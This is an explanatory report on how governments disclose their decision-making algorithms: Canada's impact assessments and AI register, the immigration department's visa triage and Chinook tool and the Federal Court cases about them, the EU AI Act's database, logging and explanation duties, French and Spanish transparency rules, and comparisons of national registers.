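Researchers struggled to match the American inventory to other records of the same systems. Matching records is easier in Canada, at least for visas, because three kinds of official record cover the same type of decision. Since 2019 a federal directive has required departments to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, for software that helps them make decisions about people. In November 2025 the government added a federal AI register. The third record is the file behind an individual refusal, and several applicants have disputed the contents of these files in the Federal Court.

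### How the impact assessment scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment" of officials, including software that follows written rules. The directive is a management policy for federal departments, not a statute. It covers only systems in production, so a department can test a system without publishing an assessment.

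According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about its mitigation measures, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level. The duties below are from the directive as it stood in 2024.

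| Level | Score | Human role | What the department must tell people | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | System may decide alone | A general published explanation of common results | None |
| II | 26–50% | System may decide alone | Notice of the system, and an individual explanation with any denial | None |
| III | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | As Level II, plus a published description of the system | The department's top official |
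| IV | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | As Level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II upwards, at least one outside expert must also review the system.

The deduction can move a system to a lower level. Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, just over the threshold, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%. That puts the system at Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department fills in both halves of the questionnaire itself. The secretariat also tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that has not investigated a risk gets a lower risk score than a department that has found it.

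The duty to explain is the strongest part of the directive. From Level II, anyone denied a benefit or service must receive a plain-language explanation of the system's role, the data it used, the criteria it applied, its output and the main factors behind the decision. At every level, departments must also document their systems' decisions and keep the data traceable, although the directive does not list what each decision record should contain. If they use proprietary software, they must keep the right to test it, and to let outsiders audit it, for an investigation or a court case.

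Many systems have no published assessment. Researchers at Western University in Ontario keep a register of 303 automated tools and found government assessments for only 4% of them, though some of those tools may fall outside the directive. Other systems are exempt because of their age. The system for electronic travel authorizations, which many visitors need before they fly, can approve an applicant without any officer. In *Uses of technology across the department*, the immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), lists that system's assessment as "not required" because the system is older than the rule.

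### What the 2025 register contains

The government launched the register on 28 November 2025. It promised to show Canadians where and how it uses AI, but it also wanted to help departments plan, avoid duplicating work and find efficiencies (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register's questions are better suited to helping departments. They cover what a system does, who built it, who uses it, its status, its data sources and its results.

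*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register. The systems belong to 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies, though some of the others may use no AI. About 44% of the systems were in development and 39% in production.

Government employees are the intended users of 86% of the systems, but that figure doesn't show whom the systems affect. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for instance, flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically triggers a search.

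About a quarter of the entries (24.4%) do not specify what data the system uses, and others mention only "internal documents". Departments rarely described training, even for tools used in medical and security screening. Some called a system a pilot, which warns readers that it may not work well, but many described tools that classify or summarise without mentioning that the tools could make mistakes. Like the study of the American inventory, this study covered only what departments wrote. Das and colleagues also did not measure how consistently different coders read the entries, so their counts are more reliable than their judgments about tone.

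The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat called the register a "minimum viable product" and warned that some entries were incomplete because it had gathered the information at different times and in different ways. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa also treats it as a starting point for discussion, not a guide to the final form. The register's early stage is a fair defence against complaints about blank fields, but it doesn't explain why the first version had no field for how officials use their judgment.

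The second version of the register is due by the end of 2026 but had apparently not appeared by early December. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted the public from January to March and promised a report on the responses for the autumn. In June it rated its work as "substantial progress" in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The plan is for the register to include how each model was trained, how departments check its quality and look for bias, and who is accountable. That would fill several of the gaps, but the plan does not mention officers' discretion.

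### How the triage models sort visa applications

IRCC began using statistical models in 2018 to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated them and added a third model for the rest of the world. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, explains that all three work the same way.

A visa applicant has to pass two tests. *Eligibility* is whether they meet the conditions for the visa, such as having enough money and being likely to leave Canada afterwards. *Admissibility* is whether something like a criminal record bars them. The models pick out routine applications and approve their eligibility automatically, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example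 of an applicant whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. Officers assess all other applications in full, and the models divide these among officers by complexity.

IRCC published the impact assessment in January 2022, four years after it began using the models. Das, Ahmed and colleagues studied the assessment in *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), along with a review by the National Research Council, the government's research agency. The system was rated Level II, and the department judged that it would have "little to no impact" on people's rights. The reviewers praised the models, which are decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions), for being easy to follow. They suggested trying more complex methods, but IRCC kept the decision trees because it could explain them. The public still cannot follow them because the assessment gives little detail about which facts about an applicant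 the models consider or how they define complexity.

The department argues that its tools have a low impact because they can only approve applications. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the full argument for a similar pair of tools, which use rules written by staff to sort work-permit applications made inside Canada. IRCC reasoned that these tools cause no negative impacts because they never refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

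Suppose two people with equally good reasons to visit Canada apply on the same day. One visited nine years ago, and the model approves her eligibility. The other has never travelled, so he has to convince an officer that he will go home, and the officer refuses him. The officer made that decision, but the model determined which applicant had to convince an officer. He is no worse off than he would have been without the model, since both would then have faced an officer. That doesn't justify the sorting if its rules unfairly favour some nationalities, and applicants cannot check the rules.

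The work-permit assessment also shows how the scoring can miss secrecy. IRCC answered "no" when asked whether the algorithm would be a trade secret, which added no risk points. Elsewhere in the form, it wrote that it may not disclose the rules, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Both answers are accurate because the question covers only commercial secrecy.

### Chinook and the notes that officers did not keep

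Chinook is a separate tool, built in 2018 on Microsoft Excel. It copies information from the department's case-management system, which holds the official file, into a spreadsheet so that officers don't have to click through many screens. One module organises the applicant's details in columns. Another provides ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. Chinook made processing 18–30% more efficient in a 2020 sample of overseas offices, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024).

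IRCC has consistently said that Chinook contains no AI and does not make or recommend decisions. This is probably right, but Chinook could still influence a decision, as a summary can. The department accepted a parliamentary committee's recommendation to assess Chinook and expected to finish in autumn 2023. Its web page on technology still lists the assessment of a spreadsheet tool of this kind as "in progress". Chinook does not appear under that name in the AI register. The Open Government Portal, where departments publish their assessments, has a record for a "processing aid" called the Administrative Activities Support Tool. IRCC planned to rebuild Chinook outside Excel, so this may be the same tool under a new name, but the connection is unconfirmed.

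Officers could type working notes into the spreadsheet while they read an application. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Chinook* explains that these notes did not go into the official file and disappeared when the officer closed the spreadsheet. IRCC did not keep them because, for privacy reasons, it did not want to create a second database of personal information. It does preserve the officer's final reasons and any *risk indicators*, keywords that officers add to alert colleagues to a suspicious trend. The official notes show any indicator that applied to the applicant, or "N/A" if none did.

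Applicants learned about the Chinook tool by suing. Abigail Ocran, from Ghana, wanted to study business in Calgary. Her refusal letter gave two seemingly contradictory reasons: the relative paying her fees was too distant a connection, and her family ties to Canada made it doubtful that she would leave. The government did not disclose that an officer had used Chinook until she went to court, according to The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*.

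### What the Federal Court held

In these cases, a judge decides only whether the officer's decision was reasonable and the process fair, not whether the applicant deserves a visa. The government chose Ocran's case to test whether a court file without Chinook's records was complete. The judge dismissed her application in February 2022 without ruling on that question, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022).

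In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) review the cases that followed. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that AI had made the decision. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision and that the use of AI did not settle whether it was reasonable. Brown did accept that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence" (quoted by BC Injury Law), although IRCC insists that Chinook is not AI. In *Raja* (2023), Justice Ahmed rejected a similar challenge because the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything important.

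In 2023, two other applicants won by challenging the officers' reasons. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly standard phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond held that standard phrases are not improper in themselves, but set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi*, the same judge found that the officer had not properly considered a student's explanation of her plans. He did not blame Chinook, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

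The Federal Court's 2024 decision in *Mehrara* dealt most directly with the missing records. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a degree in chemical engineering, had a place on a management course and wanted to restart her production business afterwards. The officer refused her a study permit and her son a visa, partly because the officer saw no logical progression in her career. The official notes included the sentence "File processed with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

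Mehrara's lawyers argued that the court could not review the decision without the working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet. They had not asked the court to order their release because the department had not kept them. Justice Battista ruled against them on each item:

- **Working notes** were passing thoughts, which the officer's final reasons replaced.
- **Risk indicators** had played no part, because the file was marked "N/A" and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.
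- **The spreadsheet** only rearranged information that was already in the official file, apart from the working notes.

Battista also refused to drop the usual legal presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. The judge reasoned that an applicant can overcome it by showing that the officer's reasons fail to address something important. Mehrara won because the officer had not responded to her detailed study plan.

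That reasoning works when the omission is visible. It helps less when a refusal relies on standard phrases that plausibly fit the file, because the notes that might show how briefly the officer looked at it are gone. Applicants have to connect the tool to a specific error, and the department deletes much of the material that could show the connection. Battista seems to have recognised the difficulty. The judge did not order the department to stop the "systematic daily deletion" of material generated by processing technology, but warned at the end of the judgment that it "may not reflect best practice" and that the result could be different in a case with risk indicators.

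The law has not moved much further in applicants' favour. The law firm Torkin Manes suggests that *Pjetracaj*, a 2025 visitor-visa case, may point to a new requirement that applicants show clear evidence of how officials used AI before a court will find a decision unfair. If judges adopt it, deleted records will make decisions even harder to challenge.

### Which record would help a refused applicant

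Only the case file connects software to a particular refusal. One sentence in Mehrara's file identified Chinook, and the file could also have shown a risk indicator.

A person refused an overseas visitor visa can infer from the impact assessment that a triage model probably sorted their application, because the models have covered the whole world since 2022. If the officer refused it on eligibility grounds, the model probably had not approved it, although officers can overturn an automatic approval. The register is less useful because it has no entry under Chinook's name.

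The directive's individual explanation should make this investigation unnecessary. The triage models are at Level II and a visa refusal appears to be the denial of a service, so on a plain reading the applicant should be told what part the model played. IRCC treats refusals as decisions made entirely by officers, which may be why applicants are not told. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that refused applicants often have no way of knowing whether automated sorting was used in their case.

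Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit immigration forums, where applicants ask strangers about their cases, and closely read the roughly 5% that concerned visitor visas. One poster's friend was refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover. He had 1,500 Canadian dollars available, but the refusal letter said his finances were insufficient. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Others compared waiting times or wondered whether a US visa would speed up their application. The posters are not a representative sample, and the study cannot show that a model caused any of these refusals. But it casts doubt on the "little to no impact" rating, because people described delays that affected job offers and whether a parent could arrive before a baby was born.

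Even the case file may omit the triage result. For work permits, IRCC sends officers a spreadsheet with the result for each application and says the public cannot see it. If a log recorded what the officer saw in that spreadsheet, a judge could at least examine it.

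## The EU AI Act's public database and logging duties

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that binds all 27 member states, requires both a public register and the kind of log that Canadian visa applicants lacked. It also gives people a right to an explanation of AI's part in a decision about them. Most of this has yet to take effect. The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days beforehand an amending law postponed them until at least December 2027. That law is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

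Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including school admissions, recruitment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Only systems in the second group go into the database.

### What providers and public authorities must enter

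*Article 49*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider to register itself and its high-risk system before putting the system on the market. Before using the system, a public authority must also register itself, select the provider's entry and record its use. A bank that uses a high-risk credit-scoring system does not have to register, because the duty on deployers covers only public bodies and those acting for them. Systems in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

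Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for running the database and requires the public part to be easy to navigate and machine-readable. Annex VIII lists the information to be registered, and the list is much shorter for police, migration and border systems.

| Who fills it in | Public entry | Restricted entry for police, migration and border systems |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, name, purpose, data used and operating logic, status, any certificate, countries, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Contact details, name, purpose, status, countries |
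| Provider that declares its system not high-risk | Contact details, name, purpose, the exemption it relies on, status | Contact details, name, purpose, status |
| Public authority using a high-risk system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of its rights and data protection assessments | Contact details, link to the provider's entry |

The instructions for use are probably the most valuable item in the table. The Act requires them to cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the human oversight it needs, whereas New York City's entries have no heading for error rates. But the instructions describe the product as the provider sells it, and an authority may use it on people very different from those in the provider's tests.

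The authority's own part has no field for when it started using the system, how many people the system affects or what officials do with the output. Some of that should be in the fundamental rights impact assessment, where the authority has to describe how it will use the system and on whom. But the public sees only a summary of the findings, and the Act sets no minimum length for it. Even a short summary would improve on the bare "yes" in the Dutch entry for Avola.

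The Act has a stronger means of enforcement than the Dutch or British registers. Under Article 26, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database may not use it, and must inform the provider or distributor. But an authority will only check if it accepts that the system is high-risk, and California's agencies answered "no" to a similar question 198 times. Each member state also decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies, so in some countries a ministry that ignores the rule may face no fine.

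### The section that the public cannot see

High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the database. Only the Commission and certain national regulators can open it. The introduction to the Act (extract on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya) limits each regulator to its own country's part.

Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed account of a border-risk model could help smugglers avoid detection. But the restriction covers the whole field, including tools that help officials examine asylum and visa applications. The Dutch police voluntarily listed their facial recognition system in the national register, and ICE published a fairly clear description of Hurricane Score, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Article 71 does not require the Commission to publish even the number of systems in the restricted section.

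Oddly, entries in the database's restricted section, which only regulators can read, contain less information than the public ones. They omit the data a system uses, its operating logic and the summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. Regulators will have to get those details another way, so the section will serve mainly as an index of systems.

Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them. This duty still applies to migration systems, which are excluded from the public database, so an asylum seeker may learn about a system that she cannot look up. For law enforcement, a separate EU directive on police data governs what people must be told.

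### Systems that providers declare not high-risk

A system in one of the Annex III areas is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk. The Act gives four grounds: the system does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify.

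The original Act required providers that claim the exemption to register anyway. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this duty. The final text keeps it, on the grounds that registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but providers no longer have to submit a short summary of why they think their system is not high-risk or a list of the countries where it is available. They still have to name the exemption they rely on and write a full assessment, which regulators can request.

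Authorities do not register their use of exempt systems, so a reader in Portugal who found an AI summariser for benefit claims in the database could not tell which offices used it. With the country list removed, the reader could not even tell whether anyone in Portugal did. Publishing the reason for an exemption would also have let outsiders challenge weak claims, as they did when DHS explained that its Palantir tool only extracted addresses.

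The change also seems to have left a drafting error, because Article 49 still lists the deleted country field among the items that providers of exempt police and migration systems must enter.

The exemption could cover much of the AI that officials use. A supplier could argue that a tool that writes summaries of asylum interviews only does preparatory work for the officer's assessment. The Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the time of the amendment, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). How the final guidelines treat summaries will probably affect the database's coverage more than the choice of fields will.

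### What a high-risk system must be able to record

*Article 12* requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider has to design the system so that the log captures events relevant to three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
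- helping the deployer monitor it in use

All three concern how well the system works, and none requires a record of how an output affected one person's case. A benefits model that logged only its software version, error messages and average daily score might arguably comply. An authority that wanted to explain individual refusals would need a fuller log than the Act clearly requires.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as police facial recognition. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. A defence lawyer could use them, for example, to find out who confirmed a mistaken match. If the Act required the same of benefits systems, their logs would record which official had reviewed a score.

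For everything else, providers have to work out for themselves what the logs should contain. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The EU usually leaves such detail to technical standards, but these are late. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still drafting standard 24970 on AI system logging. In the July 2026 amendment, lawmakers gave the delayed standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

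### How long the logs last and who can demand them

Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, sets the same minimum for providers. Neither has to keep logs that only the other controls. With a cloud service, the supplier may hold all the logs, and the authority would depend on its contract to get them.

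The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a dispute with the state. Suppose an office refuses a benefits claim in March 2028, rejects the claimant's objection in July, and a court hears her case the following January. The office could have deleted the log in September. She could argue that a period "appropriate" to deciding benefits must outlast the appeal, and she might win that argument, but the log would already be gone. The EU minimum is still a considerable improvement on the practice of Canada's immigration department, which deleted its officers' Chinook notes daily.

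Regulators have fairly strong powers to see the logs. Under Article 21, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, a competent authority can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. Deployers must also cooperate with regulators. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies, can request any information or documentation created under the Act. Under the amendment, those requests go through the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator for AI products, which must ask the provider or deployer for the material where necessary. This adds a step, but rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to approach an authority directly.

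When one company makes both a general-purpose model and a product built on it, such as a chatbot, the Commission's AI Office alone now supervises the provider. Exceptions include systems provided by police and border authorities. The AI Office can order the company to retain all the data needed to check compliance. A government office using the chatbot stays under its national regulator, so an inquiry into one bad decision could need both regulators.

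A person affected by a decision cannot demand the log under any of these provisions. They may be able to get their own data from it through a data protection request, and they can complain to a regulator, which could then ask for the rest of the log.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and in that person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions.

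The right fills a gap because, unlike the strictest European data protection rules, it still applies when an official has signed the decision. An article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

These limits could combine in the case of the rent claimant whose landlord's letter was left out of an AI summary. The model that ranked her claim as risky profiles her, so the exemption would not cover it and it would probably be high-risk. But the office could argue that it refused her for lack of evidence and that the score only prompted a check. The summary affected the refusal much more directly, but the supplier of the summarising tool may have declared it preparatory. If so, neither Article 86 nor the duty to keep logs would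 apply to it.

Even where the right to an explanation clearly applies, nothing in Article 12 requires the system to log what the office would need to explain its decision. A caseworker may have to reconstruct the system's role months later from memory and the case file. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. That would be hard without a record of what the system produced in that case.

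### What the postponement changed

| Duties | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, logging, log retention and notice for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Registration, the database and the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance by older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

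The third row comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The amendments delay only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which do not contain the articles on registration, the database or explanations. Formally, people have therefore had the right to an explanation since August 2026. An authority could reply that no system yet qualifies as high-risk, because the rules for deciding which ones do will not apply until December 2027. Early registration is unlikely for the same reason. Article 71 sets no opening date for the database and no target for the number of entries.

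For public bodies, the more serious effect is on older systems. The Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Because the amendment also moved the cut-off date for this exemption, a benefits model that a ministry introduces in November 2027 can probably stay outside the rules for almost three years. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from its first day. The amendment also extends the grace period to later copies of the same model, so an office could buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and still rely on the exemption.

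AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and policing must comply with the Act by the end of 2030 if they were in place before August 2027.

Lawmakers had a reasonable case for waiting. The standards were late, some countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and agencies forced to comply without guidance might have filled the database with poor entries. But governments are adopting AI quickly, and the systems they introduce during the delay will be missing from the database longest.

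### Rule-based software that may not count as AI

All these duties apply only to software that counts as AI under the Act. The Act's definition, quoted in the annotated *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also exclude basic data processing and some simple prediction methods.

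Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch welfare tool Avola would probably fall outside this definition, because both applied fixed rules. The boundary is not entirely clear, since the amended Act's list of AI technologies for testing bodies includes "expert and knowledge-based systems", which can be built from human rules. A supplier that wants to avoid the Act will still be able to argue that its rule-based software is not covered. The Dutch register accepts both AI and rule-based software, so its wider scope is worth keeping even after the EU database opens.

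The AI Act may in practice leave a gap where software is simplest and affects the most people. France and Spain have each dealt with this outside the Act, in very different ways.

### France's notice in the decision letter

The French duty to put a notice in decisions based on an algorithm comes from the 2016 Digital Republic Act. It covers fixed rules as well as AI and is not limited to high-risk uses. On request, the authority must also explain in understandable terms:

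- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
- its parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to that person
- the operations it carried out

The French rule is much more precise than the "main elements" required by Article 86. It would oblige a benefits office to tell a claimant, for example, that her income counted for twice as much as her household size. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the required notice has been void. France's Constitutional Council also ruled in 2018 that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules unless the authority can explain in detail how the algorithm worked in the person's case.

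The duty has exceptions, for instance where disclosure would compromise national security or the investigation of offences. The French parliament also exempted the ranking tools that universities use to sort applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. In 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted this exemption on condition that, after admissions close, each university publish the general criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms.

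The Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights ombudsman, reported in November 2024 that authorities were not meeting their transparency duties consistently, and that the human review meant to accompany some systems was minimal or missing. When an authority omits the notice, people may not know they can ask for an explanation, so a low number of requests is weak evidence of low demand. If the software that issues the letters printed the notice automatically, authorities would be less likely to forget it, but an official would still have to decide which letters needed one.

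### Spain's ruling on the BOSCO source code

In Spain, outsiders got access to a government program's software by suing. The software, BOSCO, checks who qualifies for an electricity discount. It applies fixed criteria such as income and family size, so it may well not count as AI under EU law. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. In 2018 Civio requested its specifications, test results and source code.

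Spain's transparency council granted access to everything requested except the code. The government argued that publishing the code would infringe intellectual property and expose the system to attack, and two courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and ordered access. It treated transparency about software that decides people's rights as part of the public's right to information, and held that neither intellectual property nor security justified a blanket refusal.

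Someone who has the code for a program like BOSCO and knows a household's circumstances can work through the rules and find the line that produced a wrong refusal. An order to disclose code would achieve less for a model trained on past cases, because the code that runs such a model contains little of what it learned. An outsider would also need the trained model and data to test it on, which authorities could resist releasing on privacy grounds.

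The case took seven years, too long for a household refused the discount in 2018 to wait. But the ruling can help people who have never heard of Civio, because fixing a faulty rule in the program would fix it for every later applicant.

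## What the registers show when compared

Few governments have to tell the public which algorithms they use. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, assessed 135 countries and found that 18%, or about 24, require disclosure of government algorithms, the weakest result in the index. They found credible evidence that governments in more countries, 35, had used AI in ways they class as an unacceptable risk. More than half of those cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

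Even the 18% figure is too high, because the index counts the Netherlands as having a binding duty on the basis of its Open Government Act. That act gives people access to government information in general, but no Dutch law requires anyone to use the algorithm register. Compulsory central lists of AI uses are rarer, and the OECD survey found them in only three of 36 countries. Lists of some kind are more common. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* cites one count of 69 active repositories worldwide in 2024 and another of 34 registers in the EU.

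Colombia has one of the newest disclosure duties, set out in a joint directive that its attorney general's office and ombudsman issued in September 2025. The directive requires public bodies to publish the purpose, data and developer of their algorithmic systems. It also covers access to source code or a meaningful explanation, so a Colombian campaigner could in principle request the kind of access that Civio won in the Spanish courts after seven years.

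### What governments ask about their own systems

In mid-2026 Das and Guha collected 8,368 entries from 17 national and international lists covering 72 countries. They left out registers for a single city or agency. The questions differ between lists, so they sorted them into 23 comparable fields. For example, "Human review required" and "human intervention" both became a field for human involvement.

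Every list named the system and the organisation responsible for it, and most gave a description and the system's stage of development. Questions that would help someone challenge a system were rare:

- **Appeals:** only the United States asked.
- **Risks:** the Netherlands and the United States.
- **Legal basis:** France and the Netherlands.
- **Outside evaluation:** France and the United States.

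A Dutch reader can therefore look up the law behind a system but not how to appeal against its results, and an American reader has the opposite problem. These counts depend partly on how the researchers sorted the questions. For example, the British template includes a question about what authorities have done to reduce risks, but the researchers did not count Britain among the countries that ask about risks.

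Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini (2026), in *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, found similar gaps in a different sample. They mapped 27 initiatives, including the city registers of Barcelona and Tarragona, for a UNESCO network of civil-society groups and universities. Most named the system and the agency using it, but almost none covered bias, performance for different groups of people or ways to complain. Some of the 27 are guides or research catalogues, which wouldn't be expected to include a complaints procedure, so the result is a little less damning than it sounds. The group's own template has 50 questions, including two on redress and three on incidents such as wrongly excluding someone from a service. The last question is about what information remains unavailable, and answers to it would help readers interpret blank fields like those in the Dutch and US registers.

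The national schemas do not seem to be converging either. For each pair, Das and Guha divided the number of fields in both schemas by the number in at least one, so identical schemas would score 1. The average was 0.53. Pairs that governments had launched within two years of each other averaged 0.54 and other pairs 0.50, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone comparing benefit-fraud models in two countries would typically find about half of the relevant fields in only one register.

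### Why the longest form has the most blanks

The US schema, the broadest, had the lowest mean completion, at 54.9%, while Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore answered everything they asked.

Much of this is because the extra questions are harder to answer. Any official can name a system and the department that runs it, but finding out whether an outside body has evaluated it takes work, and the answer may be embarrassing. Many of the blanks in the US entries are also allowed, because OMB requires answers about safeguards only for high-impact uses in full deployment. About 45% of the US entries describe systems still in development, for which some of the answers may not exist yet. Some of the remaining blanks are from agencies that were required to answer and didn't, such as the VA on the training question.

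The average US entry has about 11.5 of its 21 fields filled in, which is still more than the complete entries from Argentina (five) and Singapore (eight). Singapore's list is also a catalogue of technologies on offer, nearly half of them from one university, so its perfect completeness score is a poor measure of openness in government.

Das and Guha suggest that every register should have a common core: an identifier, the organisation responsible, the stage of development and the date of the last update. Governments could then add modules on risk, procurement, human involvement and appeals. This would make registers easier to compare, but a government that found the modules awkward could adopt only the core.

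### Two lists of the same country's systems

A few countries are also covered by a second list, compiled by someone else. The largest of these lists is Public Sector Tech Watch, a catalogue of technology projects in European governments. Das and Guha checked how many of its entries also appeared in each national list.

| Country | National entries | Catalogue entries | Matches | Share of catalogue entries also in the national list |
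|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 73.8% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21.3% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5.4% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4.4% |

Outsiders lack a figure for the share of systems in use that a register covers, and the last column does not supply one, because the catalogue is not a random sample of those systems. If it were, the Dutch register would contain about one in twenty of them. The two lists partly cover different kinds of systems. About 41% of the catalogue's entries are pilots, while 91% of the Dutch register's entries describe systems in operation, and Dutch authorities do not have to register a system before they deploy it.

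This explanation is weaker for Britain, where departments must publish records for pilots too, but the catalogue may also include council projects, for which records are voluntary. The researchers probably missed some matches as well. They compared names, organisations, web addresses and descriptions to find 490 possible pairs, then read them and accepted 81. They had used an AI model to translate the entries, and they could easily have missed a system with an uninformative name in one list.

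True coverage is therefore probably higher than the table shows, by an unknown amount. Das and Guha conclude that readers should treat each list as incomplete and use several together. Norway's much higher overlap may mean that its register is unusually complete, or only that both lists drew on the same sources.

### The four layers

From these results Das and Guha built a framework with four layers:

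1. **Scope:** which bodies and systems have to report.
2. **Schema:** what the form asks.
3. **Reporting:** which questions the bodies answer.
4. **Public picture:** the impression of government AI that a reader ends up with.

The framework is useful because missing information needs a different remedy at each layer. New York City's entries lack error rates because the form has no heading for them, so the city would have to change the form. The VA's missing answers about training are a reporting failure, and OMB could reject the submission. Britain's claim to have recorded all "identified" tools is a problem of scope, because it leaves out any tool that has not been identified.

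Ranking countries by the size of their registers is misleading because the registers count different things. The US inventory has 2.4 times as many entries as the Dutch register, but only 1,818 of the American uses were deployed or in pilots, about a third more than the roughly 1,370 Dutch systems in operation. The Dutch total also includes municipal systems and software that follows written rules.

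The framework does not assess whether answers are true. The Californian agencies that wrongly denied having high-risk systems would have counted as reporting well, because they had completed their forms.

### Australia's agency statements

Australia's government keeps a library of its AI uses, but Das and Guha could not include it because only approved members can open it. The public gets general statements instead, which government policy has required most federal bodies to publish since February 2025. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reports that 55 met the deadline. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* does not require agencies to list individual uses, so an agency may disclose that it uses AI to analyse data without naming any system.

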